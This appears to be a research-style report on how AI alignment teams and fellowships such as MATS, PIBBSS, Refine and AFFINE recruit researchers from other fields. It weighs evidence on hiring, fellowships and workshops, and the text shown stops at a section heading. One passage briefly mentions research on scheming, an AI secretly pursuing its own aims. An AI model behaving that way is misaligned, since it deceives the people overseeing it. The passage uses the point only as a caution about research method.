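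In Wentworth's experience, some people do see ways to begin, most notably physicists. Wentworth met many such people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. According to the post, the field recruits mainly through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. These clubs mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, and Wentworth has tried training people and found no substitute for years of technical study. Wentworth therefore recommends recruiting at about the level of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree. The post also includes a suggestion that the recruits form a mostly separate community, so that the existing field doesn't draw them towards its easier problems.

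Wentworth's hiring advice depends little on rare toolkits. In the discussion of the post, he explained that physicists stand out mainly because they know so many tools of applied mathematics. When they notice that an alignment problem resembles a familiar one, they try the tools that worked on it. This does import tools from another field, but thousands of physicists know them, and nobody has to know in advance which one will help. A team that follows this advice would look for breadth, whereas one that believes the strong version of the claim would look for a particular specialist, such as someone who understands resolution of singularities.

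### Is it a mistake to search where the light is?

A later review of the post argues that tractability can be a good reason to choose a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the keys are under the streetlight and an 80% chance that they are in the park. Searching the right place would find them 90% of the time under the light and 5% of the time in the park. Searching under the light then succeeds 18% of the time, and searching the park 4%. The park is the better choice only if the chance that the keys are under the light is below about 5%. Wentworth seems to think it is close to zero, and most of the disagreement is about that estimate.

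Theorists don't agree on which problems are the hard ones, either, so researchers who refuse to give up on a problem they consider hard may spend years on the wrong one. One commenter in the same discussion guesses that this has harmed alignment about as much as the pursuit of easy problems. Another recalls that many established language researchers dismissed neural networks for missing the true nature of language, and that the networks then improved. Despite their deep training in the subject, those researchers didn't foresee where progress would come from.

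A reply written from MATS's perspective also disputes Wentworth's description of the recruits. It put undergraduates at only about 20% of participants in the previous four or so programmes, and working professionals at about half. Student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses and two websites. These figures count against the claim about student clubs, but less clearly against the claim about skill. An earlier post, *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns*, put postdocs at about 10% of participants and said MATS wanted more of them.

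The evidence that physicists make better progress is weak. People who attend ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, have usually already found a way into the subject, so their progress doesn't show how an average physicist would do. A fair test would also count the physicists who looked at alignment, saw no way in and went back to physics. One commenter who had tried to recruit mathematics olympiad medallists and students from a leading French university reported that the people who did well in the long run were instead the most motivated ones. The commenter granted that those recruits may have been too young, so this isn't a fair test of postdocs.

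Not everyone who shares Wentworth's taste for theory accepts the post's conclusion. One of ILIAD's organisers agreed that mathematical research on alignment is neglected, but objected to the dismissal of mainstream work and praised research on sparse autoencoders and debate. Debate also fits Wentworth's argument poorly. The post presents it as Bob's easy problem, but it has attracted some very able complexity theorists and still isn't solved.

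### What do teams say they lack?

MATS has surveyed the field's needs twice. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd, 2024) reported on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024 and divided researchers into three types: Iterators, who run experiments within an existing research agenda; Connectors, who create new agendas; and Amplifiers, who manage and support other people's research.

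| Type of organisation | Most wanted in 2024 | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the largest AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors were nobody's first choice in MATS's ranking, although they most resemble the people who would bring in a new toolkit. One reason may be that an organisation doesn't need many of them. MATS observes that most organisations have a single Connector as their founder, and everyone else works on that person's agenda.

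In late 2025 teams still mostly wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the day-to-day experimental work. Senior engineers were also getting much more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code. So teams increasingly want what they call research taste, the ability to pick a promising question and judge how much to attempt without constant guidance. At the leading AI companies, people who build safety methods into commercial models need senior engineering experience, and the companies mostly find them among their own engineers. Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs.

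For technical jobs, the main gaps the interviewees named were deeper training in machine learning, experience with large codebases, communication and research taste. None of the main gaps they named for any job was a toolkit from a distant field. This is good evidence about demand but weak evidence about where breakthroughs will come from, because managers can't easily ask for a method they have never heard of, and many of the interviewees were hiring for existing agendas. The results are impressions from interviews, not counts, and MATS has an interest in the subject because it trains people for these jobs.

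The shortage of supervisors is especially hard on outsiders. A team that can't spare time to train people has to avoid bad hires, so it favors candidates it has worked with or whom a trusted colleague recommends. General academic references don't help much because, interviewees told MATS, every professor calls their students brilliant. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*). An excellent statistical physicist whom nobody in alignment has worked with may therefore lose out to a weaker candidate.

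More outsiders are now trying to join AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals making serious efforts to enter the field, reports that the field's calls for people from other domains have been answered. If supervision is the bottleneck, more applicants won't help much by themselves. About 18 months after the first survey, Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gain in building up the field was to recruit Amplifiers. By freeing a senior researcher's time, a good research manager could make room for a specialist the team would otherwise have to turn away.

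### The case for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell called for a different kind of outsider. People's choices and judgements supply the training signal for alignment methods. If reasoning errors, emotions or biases distort those judgements, even a perfect learning algorithm will learn the distortion. Only experiments on people can settle how large these effects are and which ways of asking questions reduce them.

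They also wanted these experiments to start before the AI systems were ready. In 2019, safety researchers mostly tested their ideas in video games and other simple simulated worlds, but Irving and Askell expected some problems to appear only when people discuss difficult questions in ordinary language. People could play the part of the AI systems in the meantime, as they did in Barnes's debates.

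OpenAI announced in 2019 that it was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it, according to Irving and Askell. The proposal seems to have created few jobs; a later guide for people with behavioural training gave a rough guess of at most two openings a year, for leading quantitative cognitive scientists. But the idea continued in UK AISI's cognitive science agenda.

Part of the original argument is out of date, because language models can now debate in ordinary language and people no longer have to stand in for them. The rest still applies wherever people judge the output. The argument also makes a better case for a specific toolkit than Wentworth's does, because it specifies the problem, the method and the reason machine-learning researchers are likely to do it badly. An engineer can easily run a survey but may not notice that the order of the answers changed the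 result.

### The case for machine-learning academics

Established academics in machine learning are much closer to alignment than physicists or psychologists, and they far outnumber alignment researchers. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the older field that studies how computers handle text, that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability often rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the older field's usual conferences and journals. An academic who knows that literature could save a team months of work without importing anything from a distant field.

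Academics can also bring habits of criticism. A paper described in Transformer compares research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group who already expect AI systems to go rogue may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers did. This is a useful contribution from a distant field, although it is a warning about method rather than a new technique.

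Many academics used to see alignment as a fringe subject, but that is much less of an obstacle now. Harvard's Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety is a very popular topic among students. Computing power and speed are harder problems, since universities can't train the largest models and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. A professor who joins a company gets better access to models but loses some freedom to publish and probably stops training doctoral students, so a team may do better to fund a professor's group than to hire the professor.

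These considerations also count against Wentworth's separate community. The complaints about reinvented methods suggest that physicists who mostly talk to each other would repeat a lot of existing work, although separation could protect new ideas from the field's assumptions.

### Ten people and two approaches

The choice between more of the same and something different can be made more precise with an example. Suppose ten people work on one approach that has a 30% chance of succeeding. Their manager considers moving two of the ten positions to an import with a 5% chance, whose success is independent of the first approach. If the remaining eight people still have a 30% chance, the chance that at least one approach works is:

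1 − (0.70 × 0.95) = 33.5%

The import is therefore worth trying, although it is six times less likely to succeed than the main approach. But losing two people may hurt the first approach. Let p be its chance with ten people, p′ its chance with eight, and q the import's chance. The import raises the total only if:

q > (p − p′) / (1 − p′)

If p is 30% and q is 5%, p′ must be above about 26.3%. The manager can therefore accept a drop of up to about 3.7 percentage points in the first approach's chance of success. Whether two people add more than that depends on how quickly the benefit of adding people falls off.

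| What happens to the first approach | Its chance with eight people | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| It loses nothing | 30% | 33.5% |
| Its chance grows with the square root of the team's size | 26.8% | 30.5% |
| The same, but the new hires take up half of one colleague's time | 26.0% | 29.7% |
| Each person adds an equal, independent chance | 24.8% | 28.6% |

In the last two cases, the team would do better to keep all ten people on the first approach. The shortage of supervisors matters so much because, as in the third case, half of one person's time is enough to turn a small gain into a small loss. The 5% is also easy to overestimate, since researchers who move far from their earlier work tend to be less successful.

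Correlation reduces the benefit further. Two approaches often depend on the same assumption, such as that researchers can find a model's aims by looking at its internal activity. If half of the import's successes would come in cases where the first approach also works, the import adds 2.5 percentage points instead of 3.5, and the first approach's chance of success can't fall below 27.5% without lowering the team's overall chance. If all of the import's successes would come in such cases, it adds nothing. The team therefore has a reason to prefer an outsider whose method would fail for different reasons, even if another candidate's method is a little more likely to work. A second interpretability method may be more likely to succeed than a new debate protocol and still add less to a team that already does interpretability.

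A short deadline usually favours the existing approach. Suppose the team has three years, which gives the existing approach a 20% chance of success and the import only 1%, because the newcomers spend much of that time learning the problem. The import is then worthwhile only if it lowers the existing approach's chance by less than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone replying to Wentworth made a similar point about adoption, that if advanced AI is five years away or less, companies are unlikely to switch to a completely new way of building it in time. But if the existing approach has no real chance of meeting the deadline, the team loses little by giving it up.

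A funder responsible for the whole field can reach a different answer from a manager. If 1,000 people work on the first approach and its chance of success again grows with the square root of their number, moving two of them to an import lowers that chance from 30% to about 29.97%. An independent import then needs only about a 0.04% chance of success to justify the move. A funder can reasonably support an odd project that every team was right to turn down. This assumes that all 1,000 people work on one approach and that success is worth the same whichever approach achieves it.

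### Hiring, collaborating or training

Even a team that decides to import a toolkit may not need to hire anyone. The options are easiest to compare by how much working time each would lose. Suppose a new hire would need six months to learn enough about alignment, counting the time colleagues spend teaching them. A university collaborator could start immediately, but the partners would lose a quarter of their working time to explaining things to each other. Collaboration would lose only three months on a one-year project, so it would be better than hiring. The two would lose the same amount of time on a two-year project, and hiring would be better on anything longer. If someone already on the team could learn the necessary part of the toolkit in two months, training them would lose less time than either option on any project longer than eight months.

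Training an insider makes sense when the team needs a small, well-understood part of the toolkit, such as the Bradley–Terry rule in RLHF. It also suits fast-moving research, where people who already follow the latest models have an advantage. But training becomes unrealistic when the useful part takes years to learn, as it does in much of algebraic geometry. An insider who knows only the introductory results may also fail to notice when a theorem's assumptions don't hold.

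Collaboration works best once someone has stated the problem in the specialist's terms. A complexity theorist can improve a debate protocol without joining an AI company, because the protocol and the standard for judging it are both written down. A psychologist could likewise design a single experiment on how people judge long arguments, with the alignment team supplying the models.

The case for hiring a specialist is strongest when nobody has stated the problem yet, and when the work will last for years. Turning a vague worry into a problem a specialist can solve takes frequent conversation and many false starts, which are hard to fit into a monthly call. A team that tests every new model on human judges might also need a permanent social scientist. Any team that hires a specialist should have someone who can evaluate the specialist's work. If no one on the team can follow the mathematics,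 it could hire two people from the same field or pay an outside expert to review the work.

Teams could also collaborate with outsiders before hiring them. Some of the organisations that MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as they can now. But a four-week trial would mostly measure how much an outsider already knew about alignment. Several months of joint work on one problem would show whether the outsider's toolkit fits and give them a reference from someone the team trusts.

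## What have fellowships for outsiders produced?

A fellowship lets an alignment researcher and an outsider work together for a few months before either commits to more. Fellowships have introduced dozens of researchers from other fields to alignment, and some have stayed. It is much less clear whether they stayed because of the programmes, or whether the programmes have made a breakthrough any more likely.

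Four programmes made quite different choices about whom to recruit and how to teach them.

| Programme | Whom it sought | Who guided participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine (2022) | People with radically different research agendas | The organisers | 3 months |
| PIBBSS (since 2022) | Researchers who study complex or intelligent behaviour in nature and society | Usually an alignment researcher with one or two fellows | 3 months |
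| MATS (since 2021) | People suited to an established mentor's research | The mentor and a research manager | 12 weeks in 2026, then an optional extension |
| AFFINE (2026) | Promising newcomers to alignment | Mostly each other, with mentors on hand | 1 month |

### Refine's zero out of five

Adam Shimi ran Refine at Conjecture, an AI safety company. It was meant to produce more people with their own research agendas, like Wentworth and Christiano, rather than more people to work on existing ones. A few weeks after the first group finished, Shimi assessed the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) and scored them as zero out of five. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one needed to learn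 more before working on alignment directly.

Refine's five participants wrote about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, and all said the programme was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. But Shimi judged Refine by its original aim and looked for the reasons it had failed.

Refine advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supply much of AI safety's staff. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and Shimi thought the programme never had any chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. The selection was also too loose. To do independent research straight after a programme, someone has to want to start soon, cope with the stress and uncertain income, come up with ideas, and learn from mistakes. Every participant fell short on at least one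 of these.

Shimi also came to think the teaching should have started with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in proposed solutions. Instead, participants mostly discussed two of Conjecture's own ideas and got feedback on theirs. They did come to understand the problem well, but if they had done so sooner, the organisers would have spent less time translating participants' ideas into something relevant to alignment.

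Zero out of five was a harsh score for Refine, because very few people have ever started a successful alignment agenda and its participants had only three months. Kidd (2024), in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, puts the ideal training time for Connectors, the people who create new agendas, at 12 to 24 months. Five people are also too few to show much. Even if each had a 20% chance of success, which would be remarkably high, there would be a 33% chance (0.8^5) that all five would fail.

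More time would not have brought in outsiders such as linguists, however. Refine recruited from the existing community, and some of its participants already worked in alignment, so its result is weak evidence against outsiders. It is better evidence that organisers won't find many unusual thinkers by recruiting within that community.

Shimi came to doubt the aim of training people to invent new agendas, because it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation of researchers. Conjecture planned no further groups, partly because MATS and PIBBSS were already training new researchers.

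### PIBBSS goes to other fields

PIBBSS reached people whom Refine missed. In 2022, it accepted 20 of 121 applicants. About five of the fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. Sixteen of the 20 had little or no experience of technical discussions about AI risk. They spent six weeks in a reading group on the subject before their projects began.

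The organisers judged that 6 to 10 fellows made interesting progress and that the programme made a significant difference to 12. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative, including six who thought it was better.

The fellows' results varied with the kind of problem they worked on. Slightly over half of the projects dealt with the theory of agents, complex systems or minds, and about half of those gained momentum. Philosophers and neuroscientists already ask similar questions in similar terms, so the fellows could start quickly. Projects on today's machine-learning systems had more mixed results, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards than about the other projects. An evolutionary biologist who wanted to explain something about deep learning first had to work out which parts of the two subjects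 corresponded, and often needed a new vocabulary. Most of the machine-learning projects that did well came from fellows who already knew some machine learning.

The fellows made progress most easily on questions close to their own disciplines, and the organisers themselves described the benefit of that work for alignment as mostly indirect. This weakens the case that distant toolkits will soon change how developers train AI.

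During the summer, PIBBSS fellows also finished little that others could read. The organisers suspected that academics held back short write-ups because full papers count for more in their careers. The programme attracted fewer legal, political and economic theorists than the organisers wanted.

### More experience and more structure

The organisers responded by recruiting more experienced people and asking more of them. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić report in *Retrospective* (2024) that the 18 fellows of 2023 had, on average, about three more years of research experience than the first group. The typical fellow was a late-stage PhD student or a postdoc. Fellows now spent six weeks together in Prague, wrote reports at the start, middle and end of their projects, and presented their results at a public symposium. Ammann and Nešić thought that the research had improved and that more people were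 moving into AI risk work.

Some projects applied a distant field's toolkit fairly directly. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, used tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to design a liability system for AI developers that covers disasters too large to insure. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, tested whether groups of language models develop abilities that single models lack. Another fellow reported that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" into interpretability and that some may be no use there. Such a finding can save other researchers time.

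The 2024 fellowship moved to a London office shared with other AI safety researchers. Its 12 fellows were still more senior than the previous cohort and worked more on current AI systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders. He found that some of their dictionary elements appear together far more often than most, contrary to the common assumption that the elements switch on independently. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics, worked on singular learning theory and derived smaller terms that the formula nL + λ ln n leaves out.

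PIBBSS reports that six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10, and that eight of nine were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. One mentor described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper" in mechanistic interpretability, which is a good result for a newcomer after three months but far from a breakthrough.

Ammann was less positive about the early research. In the discussion below Kidd's post, *Why I funded PIBBSS*, she wrote after stepping down as head of PIBBSS that she "wasn't entirely happy" with what the first two years had produced. She had seen many compelling theoretical ideas come to nothing because nobody had found a way to test them on a real system. PIBBSS therefore began to include some fellows with experimental machine-learning projects. Ammann wanted about 10% to 15% of fellows to do such work, enough to influence the others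 without turning PIBBSS into a second MATS.

### Fewer disciplines, longer posts

PIBBSS has since changed its name to Principles of Intelligence. No comparable retrospective seems to be public for its 2025 or 2026 fellowship. In early 2026, the organization counted 73 alumni in government, AI safety labs and universities, but many fellows already worked at universities before the fellowship, so this is a poor measure of how many changed direction.

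PIBBSS has since given researchers more time, beginning in 2024 with affiliate posts of six months or more. It said in a funding request that senior theorists often struggle to enter alignment because they have never done machine-learning engineering, so it pairs them with people who have. For 2026, Principles of Intelligence advertised two-year posts on the mathematics of interpretability at the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto.

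It also ran a research residency with Iliad, the group behind the alignment theory conference. In 2026, Iliad turned this into a month-long taught introduction to alignment and a three-month fellowship with mentors. Both are for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, and those who do well in the introduction can go on to the fellowship.

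In July 2026 PrincInt set up its own research division. *Introducing PIRAMID* describes three teams that use statistical physics to make interpretability more rigorous. One develops theory, one builds interpretability tools, and one makes artificial datasets with a known structure so that the other two can check their results. Several of the division's leaders were previously affiliates, whom PrincInt hired to test possible research directions.

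The summer fellowship still invites biologists, economists and political theorists, but most of the new long-term posts are for physicists and mathematicians. In 2024 Kidd worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability when the field needed a home for "weird ideas". Its research director, Lucas Teixeira, replied that it still aimed for new concepts and that quick experiments on current systems help to produce them. Favouring physicists and mathematicians may be sensible if the fellowships made the most progress in physics, but it also means PIBBSS will learn less about whether the other disciplines could have contributed.

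### MATS starts from the mentor

At MATS, established researchers decide what to work on and then choose people to help them. According to MATS, only 10% of its participants in winter 2023–24 had a PhD, whereas the typical 2023 PIBBSS fellow had one or was close to finishing it.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and it made about 120 offers. Applicants for experimental research got a score before mentors saw them:

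score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.85 if their experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. Suppose two applicants score 8 on every component before this adjustment, but one has directly relevant experience and the other has done all their research in evolutionary biology. The first applicant's total is 8, and the biologist's is 0.50 × 4.8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8 = 6.4.

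MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* (2026) concludes that these discounts are close to ideal. But it tested how well the scores predict which applicants mentors pick, and mentors with existing agendas have good reason to prefer people who already know the subject. The analysis can't show whether the biologist would have done worse research.

MATS has the most impressive outcome figures of the four programmes. By its autumn 2026 call for applicants, it had trained more than 500 researchers, who had co-written over 200 papers. It reports that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security and 10% have co-founded startups in the field.

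These startups include Timaeus and Simplex, which MATS lists among its alumni's successes. Both work with imported toolkits: Timaeus uses singular learning theory and Simplex uses computational mechanics. So a programme can help people who import methods from distant fields without setting out to recruit from those fields, perhaps because these people also need colleagues, money and an introduction to alignment.

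### AFFINE's month without output

In spring 2026, AFFINE brought 30 people to a chateau near Prague for a month. Most had a background in science or engineering, and their knowledge of alignment varied widely. The organisers believe researchers have not yet stated the core problems of alignment well. They think programmes that expect results within months push newcomers to accept someone else's statement of the problem and work on whatever is easiest to finish.

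AFFINE therefore did not ask participants for papers or projects. Alignment theorists gave talks and individual advice, but participants did most of the teaching, using an app to list topics they were willing to explain. The organizers hoped that explaining an idea would make people reconsider it. This is one answer to Conjecture's earlier warning that newcomers absorb the assumptions of the established researchers who train them.

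AFFINE reports that participants at first doubted that their output would go unjudged, and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and that nobody expected much progress in a month. Some participants worked in governance or public communication and had no plans to do research. The organisers had regarded this as a flaw, but these participants found the seminar more useful than governance events, so future seminars will deliberately include some people like them.

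Participants' average ratings were 8.6 out of 10 for the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment and 9.1 for their willingness to recommend it, though a month in a chateau with interesting people would probably get high ratings in any case. The organisers most wanted people to hold the whole problem in mind and think freely about it, and they admit that they can't measure this. They don't name a new framing that came out of the month, though it would be unreasonable to expect one so soon.

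AFFINE looked for newcomers to alignment rather than people from other disciplines, so it is more useful as a comparison with Refine than as an example of a fellowship for outsiders. Both sets of organisers hoped for original thinking about the whole problem, and decided afterwards that they should have introduced the hard parts of alignment more deliberately at the start.

### Did the programmes cause any of this?

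People who apply to an alignment fellowship are already interested in alignment, and the organisers choose the most promising. Many would have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 participants what they would otherwise have done, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said independent alignment research with one. If 16 of a programme's 20 fellows later work in alignment, the programme can truthfully report that 80% of its fellows entered the field. But if 12 of those 16 would have done so anyway, the programme made the difference for only 20% of its fellows.

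The figures also depend on who responds. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78% of the 72 alumni who completed a survey were doing alignment work. Those 72 were 46% of the roughly 157 alumni it covered. The share among all of them would be 36% if none of the others worked on alignment and 90% if they all did. The true share is probably well inside that range, but 78% may be too high because alumni who have left the field have less reason to respond.

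Mentor ratings have a similar weakness, because mentors helped to choose the people they rate. MATS (2026) analysed several years of selection data and found that a mentor's separate scores for a trainee mostly reflected one overall impression. Applications predicted these scores poorly, explaining 8% to 34% of the variation, depending on the year. Since applications are a poor guide to how well trainees will do over three months, organisers can hardly use them to identify who will make a breakthrough.

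It is also unclear which programme deserves credit for a success. MATS and PIBBSS both list Simplex. Ammann calls Simplex's work on computational mechanics a great example of what PIBBSS can support, but notes that the ideas were already relatively mature. PIBBSS may well have sped up their development without having produced them.

A fellowship may help its participants without helping alignment. In 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni about what the programme had done for them. Better skills had the most mentions, with 32, but a stronger résumé had 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. Unlike better skills, which add something to the field, a stronger résumé may only decide which of two capable people gets a job.

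Comparison groups would be fairly easy to arrange. PIBBSS interviewed about 40 people in 2022 and accepted half of them, so it could have followed the other half too. MATS could follow the roughly 63 people it put on its waiting list for the summer of 2026. Better still, a programme could choose by lottery among applicants it considers equally promising, then compare the two groups after three years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (2025) describes projects the foundation supported at both PIBBSS and MATS. Such a funder could ask both programmes to collect the same data.

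A single year of PIBBSS would still be too small a sample for a firm answer. If 12 of 20 fellows went into alignment and only 6 of 20 rejected finalists did, the difference could be luck. Breakthroughs are far rarer than career changes. Even if one fellow in 100 made one, which would be an excellent rate, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 fellows from the first three years would. So we can't judge whether PIBBSS works by its lack of a clear breakthrough, or by a single famous success if one came.

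### Which design choices seem to help?

Targeted outreach is the best-supported way to attract people from distant fields. Refine and PIBBSS both looked for new perspectives in 2022, but only PIBBSS made a special effort to contact other disciplines, and it attracted a far more varied group. Even so, it struggled to attract social theorists, and Shimi thought every training programme had trouble recruiting from the fields furthest from alignment. A programme that wants a particular toolkit will probably have to approach the people who have it. However, this evidence doesn't show that a more varied group does better research.

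The case for teaching the problem early is moderately strong. The organisers of Refine and AFFINE regretted doing too little of it. PIBBSS's organisers were happy with their introduction to AI risk but found that fellows needed more machine learning, and planned to teach more of it the following year. This agreement is reassuring because the three programmes had different aims and participants. But the evidence is organisers' opinions, and the PIBBSS fellows who already knew machine learning may have been stronger researchers in other ways. Teaching the problem doesn't have to pass on the field's assumptions. Shimi's exercise of attacking existing proposals would teach newcomers about the problem while encouraging them to disagree with established researchers.

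A mentor who can translate between alignment and the fellow's discipline probably helps too, but the evidence is weaker. The projects that struggled at PIBBSS in 2022 were the ones that needed the most translation. But a few fellows worked without a mentor in 2023, and Ammann and Nešić thought this went well. They had allowed it only for people who had shown they could work independently and whose ideas already looked exciting, so their success is weak evidence about other fellows. A fellow with a clear question may need an engineer more than a mentor, as the later pairing of theorists with engineers suggests. Good mentors are scarce, but most of those surveyed at PIBBSS thought their time was well spent, so mentoring an outsider may be less of a burden than it seems.

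There is a good argument for funding fellows after the programme ends, but little direct evidence. Three months is very short for learning a new field and finishing a project in it, and feedback on the 2024 fellowship included a request for more structured support afterwards. AFFINE's organisers planned to follow their month-long seminar with an 11-month fellowship, but *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* shows that they were still raising the money when they announced the seminar.

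MATS reports that of the 36 people who stayed on for its extension after one programme in 2024, 75% published results in some form and 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. These results look encouraging, but people who stay on are usually the ones for whom the programme is going well, so they would probably have done better than average even without the extra months.

PIBBSS estimated that an extra three-month fellow would cost about $30,000 and a six-month affiliate about $50,000. With $300,000, a funder could support ten fellows to test more toolkits, or six affiliates to give each toolkit more time. The funder could also pay for six fellows first and then keep the best two as affiliates, for about $280,000. Because applications are a poor guide to how people will do, there is a good case for deciding whom to keep after seeing their work.

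## Do workshops, prizes and open calls bring in useful outsiders?

A fellowship for one outsider can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so funders also try to reach many people at once through workshops, prizes and open calls. Experiments show that meetings create new teams, but it is less clear that they bring distant fields together. Prize contests have a better record with outsiders, but that record comes from problems whose solutions a company could test, and few alignment problems are like that.

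### Ninety minutes in the same room

In 2012, Harvard's medical school offered grants for new uses of medical imaging, and about 400 researchers attended one of three evening events to qualify. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned the attendees to rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where they looked at each other's posters and talked for 90 minutes. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so pairs differed mainly in whether they had a chance to meet face to face.

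Two researchers who attended on the same night but in different rooms had a 0.16% chance of applying for a grant together. For two in the same room, the chance was 0.28%, or 75% higher, though this estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 4% to 112%). The absolute effect was small. Of the 19 same-room pairs that applied together, about 11 would probably have done so anyway. Reviewers scored the applications from same-room pairs no higher than the others.

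The extra teams were mainly made up of researchers from the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. Sharing a room raised the chance that such a pair would apply together from 0.35% to 0.94%, but had no detectable effect on pairs from different areas. A large poster session may therefore mostly connect interpretability researchers with each other, rather than with algebraic geometers.

*Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) followed 306 of the participants for six years and found a different pattern. They had worn electronic badges that recorded who talked to whom. The paper estimated that a conversation between two people in the same clinical area led to about one fewer joint paper, perhaps because it steered both towards other partners. A conversation led to about 1.2 more joint papers when their areas partly overlapped, though the interval runs from −0.2 to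 2.6, and made almost no difference when their areas didn't overlap.

Lane and colleagues conclude that people benefit most from meeting when they share some knowledge but not too much. However, only 1.9% of pairs counted as partly overlapping, and in such a pair one researcher might work on neurology and the other on both neurology and endocrinology. A pure mathematician and someone who studies chatbots are much further apart, so the pairs with no overlap are a better guide to them.

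### Conferences designed to form teams

Scialog, a series of three-day conferences run by an American research funder, puts more pressure on participants to team up. About 50 early-career scientists from several disciplines meet in assigned groups, then form teams of two to four at the end and write proposals. The funder funds five to eight of the proposals.

Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Catalyzing collaborations*, studied four of these conferences. The organisers used software to mix disciplines and methods within each group. It produced many timetables that were almost equally good, so which strangers met was partly arbitrary. For one conference, the researchers compared the actual timetable with 2,500 others that the organisers could have chosen. Two strangers who shared a session of three or four people had about a 13% chance of joining the same team (odds of 0.15), compared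 with under 2% (odds of 0.017) for two who didn't meet but would have under another timetable.

This effect is far larger than the one at Harvard. Small groups give each person more time to talk, and participants who must submit a proposal before they go home have little chance to find partners elsewhere. The groups were deliberately mixed, so the result is also more encouraging for teams that cross disciplines, although the study doesn't give separate figures for pairs from the most distant fields. Time spent together had no significant effect on whether a team's proposal won funding.

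A useful alignment team may need three people: a specialist with the toolkit, an alignment researcher who knows the problem, and an engineer who can run the tests. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) looked at how teams of three formed at the same four conferences. It divided the length of each session by the number of people in it to get "scaled minutes", so ten scaled minutes could be 30 minutes in a group of three or 90 in a group of nine. The table shows how much ten scaled minutes multiplied a trio's odds of forming a team, calculated from the paper's model.

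| Who met before the team formed | Increase in odds |
|---|---|
| All three together | 22 times |
| All three pairs, but separately | 13 times |
| Two of the three pairs, separately | 7 times |
| One pair | 2.4 times |

This suggests seating all three people at one table instead of introducing them in pairs. Any particular trio is still unlikely to form a team. In the model, the chance rises from about 1 in 20,000 with no contact to about 1 in 900 after ten scaled minutes together, so an organiser needs many small groups to get a few teams. The link between contact and team formation is a correlation, and only 52 trios formed teams.

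New teams may not last, either. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* tested week-long "Innovation Labs" for early-career medical researchers. Participants reported writing more grant proposals than the control group, but their collaboration networks did not grow measurably. The researchers suggest that dedicated funding might help such teams continue. An organiser with a fixed budget might therefore run a smaller workshop and save some money for teams that still want to work together a few months later.

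### Who meets at ILIAD?

ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, has brought together more than 100 people in Berkeley each summer since 2024. According to *Announcing ILIAD*, the first conference had tracks on singular learning theory and computational mechanics, among other topics. The speakers included James Crutchfield, a physicist who helped found computational mechanics, as well as Shai and Riechers, who apply it to language models. Few other events bring together the people who developed a toolkit and those importing it.

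*Announcing ILIAD2* lists six confirmed attendees for the 2025 conference, five of whom were on the 2024 list of speakers. Repeated contact helps people who already work on an imported toolkit, but it does little to find the next one. The organisers don't seem to have published a count of the teams or papers that began at ILIAD, so its effect on research is hard to judge.

ILIAD also lets participants propose and lead their own sessions, so they may spend most of the week with people whose work they already understand. The Scialog results suggest adding a few assigned sessions of three or four people who don't know each other.

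### When outsiders win contests

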